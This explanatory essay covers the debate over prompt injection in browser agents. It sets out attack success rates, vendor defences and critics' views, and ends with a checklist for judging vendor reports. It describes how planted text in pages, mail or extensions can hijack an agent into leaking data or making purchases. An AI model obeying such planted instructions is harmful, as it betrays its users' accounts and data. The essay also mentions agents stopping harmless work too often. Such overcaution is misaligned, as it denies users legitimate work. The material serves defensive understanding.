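Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection," has argued for years that browser agents may be impossible to build safely. When Anthropic reported an 11.2% attack success rate, he called it "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) and said he struggled to see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk.

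OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to scams, which societies manage but never eliminate. It gives the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and some lies will work, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious cases. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. If the software detects that the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval.

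In December 2025, The Decoder called the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can help people resist, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the vendor can fix. The causes do differ, but that doesn't show that the risk is unmanageable. A stronger objection is that banks manage fraud by tracking losses, capping transactions and often reimbursing victims, and browser agents mostly lack such arrangements. No vendor seems to publish losses from hijacked browser agents, and Anthropic's help page makes users responsible for every purchase and message. The refund example is also a better argument for capping the damage than for accepting a low attack success rate.

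The 2026 figures have led both Anthropic and Google to use bolder language. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quoted in July 2026, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet." His colleague Thariq Shihipar went further and said that the company's post on auto mode should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta," Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. "Defeating" is too strong, because auto mode leaves all three in place and uses models to judge what happens between them. At Google, Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" and speaks of making Chrome's defenses "ironclad," but gives no success rate.

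In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases."

Willison has become somewhat less sceptical of claims of robustness. In June, after 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running Opus 4.6 failed, he wrote that training appeared to make attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that automatic checks are better than constant approval requests. He said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted "more independent confirmation."

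The two sides now disagree more about what a low attack success rate justifies than about how hard the attacks are. Willison's caution is more convincing for irreversible harm, because one successful attack can do more harm than all the time the agent saved was worth. The comparison with fraud works better for small losses that someone can detect and reverse. Vendors could strengthen their case by offering to cover those losses.

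### Questions to ask about a report

Each of these questions affects a decision that a buyer or journalist has to make.

- **Does the result cover the product and settings I would use?** If it covers only the model, or a stricter permission mode, don't use it to decide whether the agent can work unattended.
- **Could the attackers revise their attacks against this version with its safeguards on?** If not, keep the agent out of accounts where one mistake would be irreversible, such as payroll or a main email account.
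- **How many scenarios did the attackers break, and with how many attempts?** A low rate per attempt is little comfort for a mailbox that strangers can write to all day.
- **Where could the attackers plant text, and did the tests include other extensions?** If they tested only web pages, use a separate browser profile with no other extensions.
- **What can't the agent do even if an attacker controls it completely?** Use the answer to choose which accounts to connect. If the vendor can't give one, assume that a hijacker could use every account in the profile.
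- **How often does the agent stop harmless work or ask for approval?** If it does so constantly, staff will approve everything or turn the protection off, so try it on real tasks before buying it for a whole office.
- **Who pays when an attack succeeds?** If the user does, don't give the agent a payment card without a low spending limit.
- **Who chose the attacks, and who could have stopped publication?** A journalist needs to know this before calling a test independent, and should put the number of scenarios in the story before putting "solved" in the headline.
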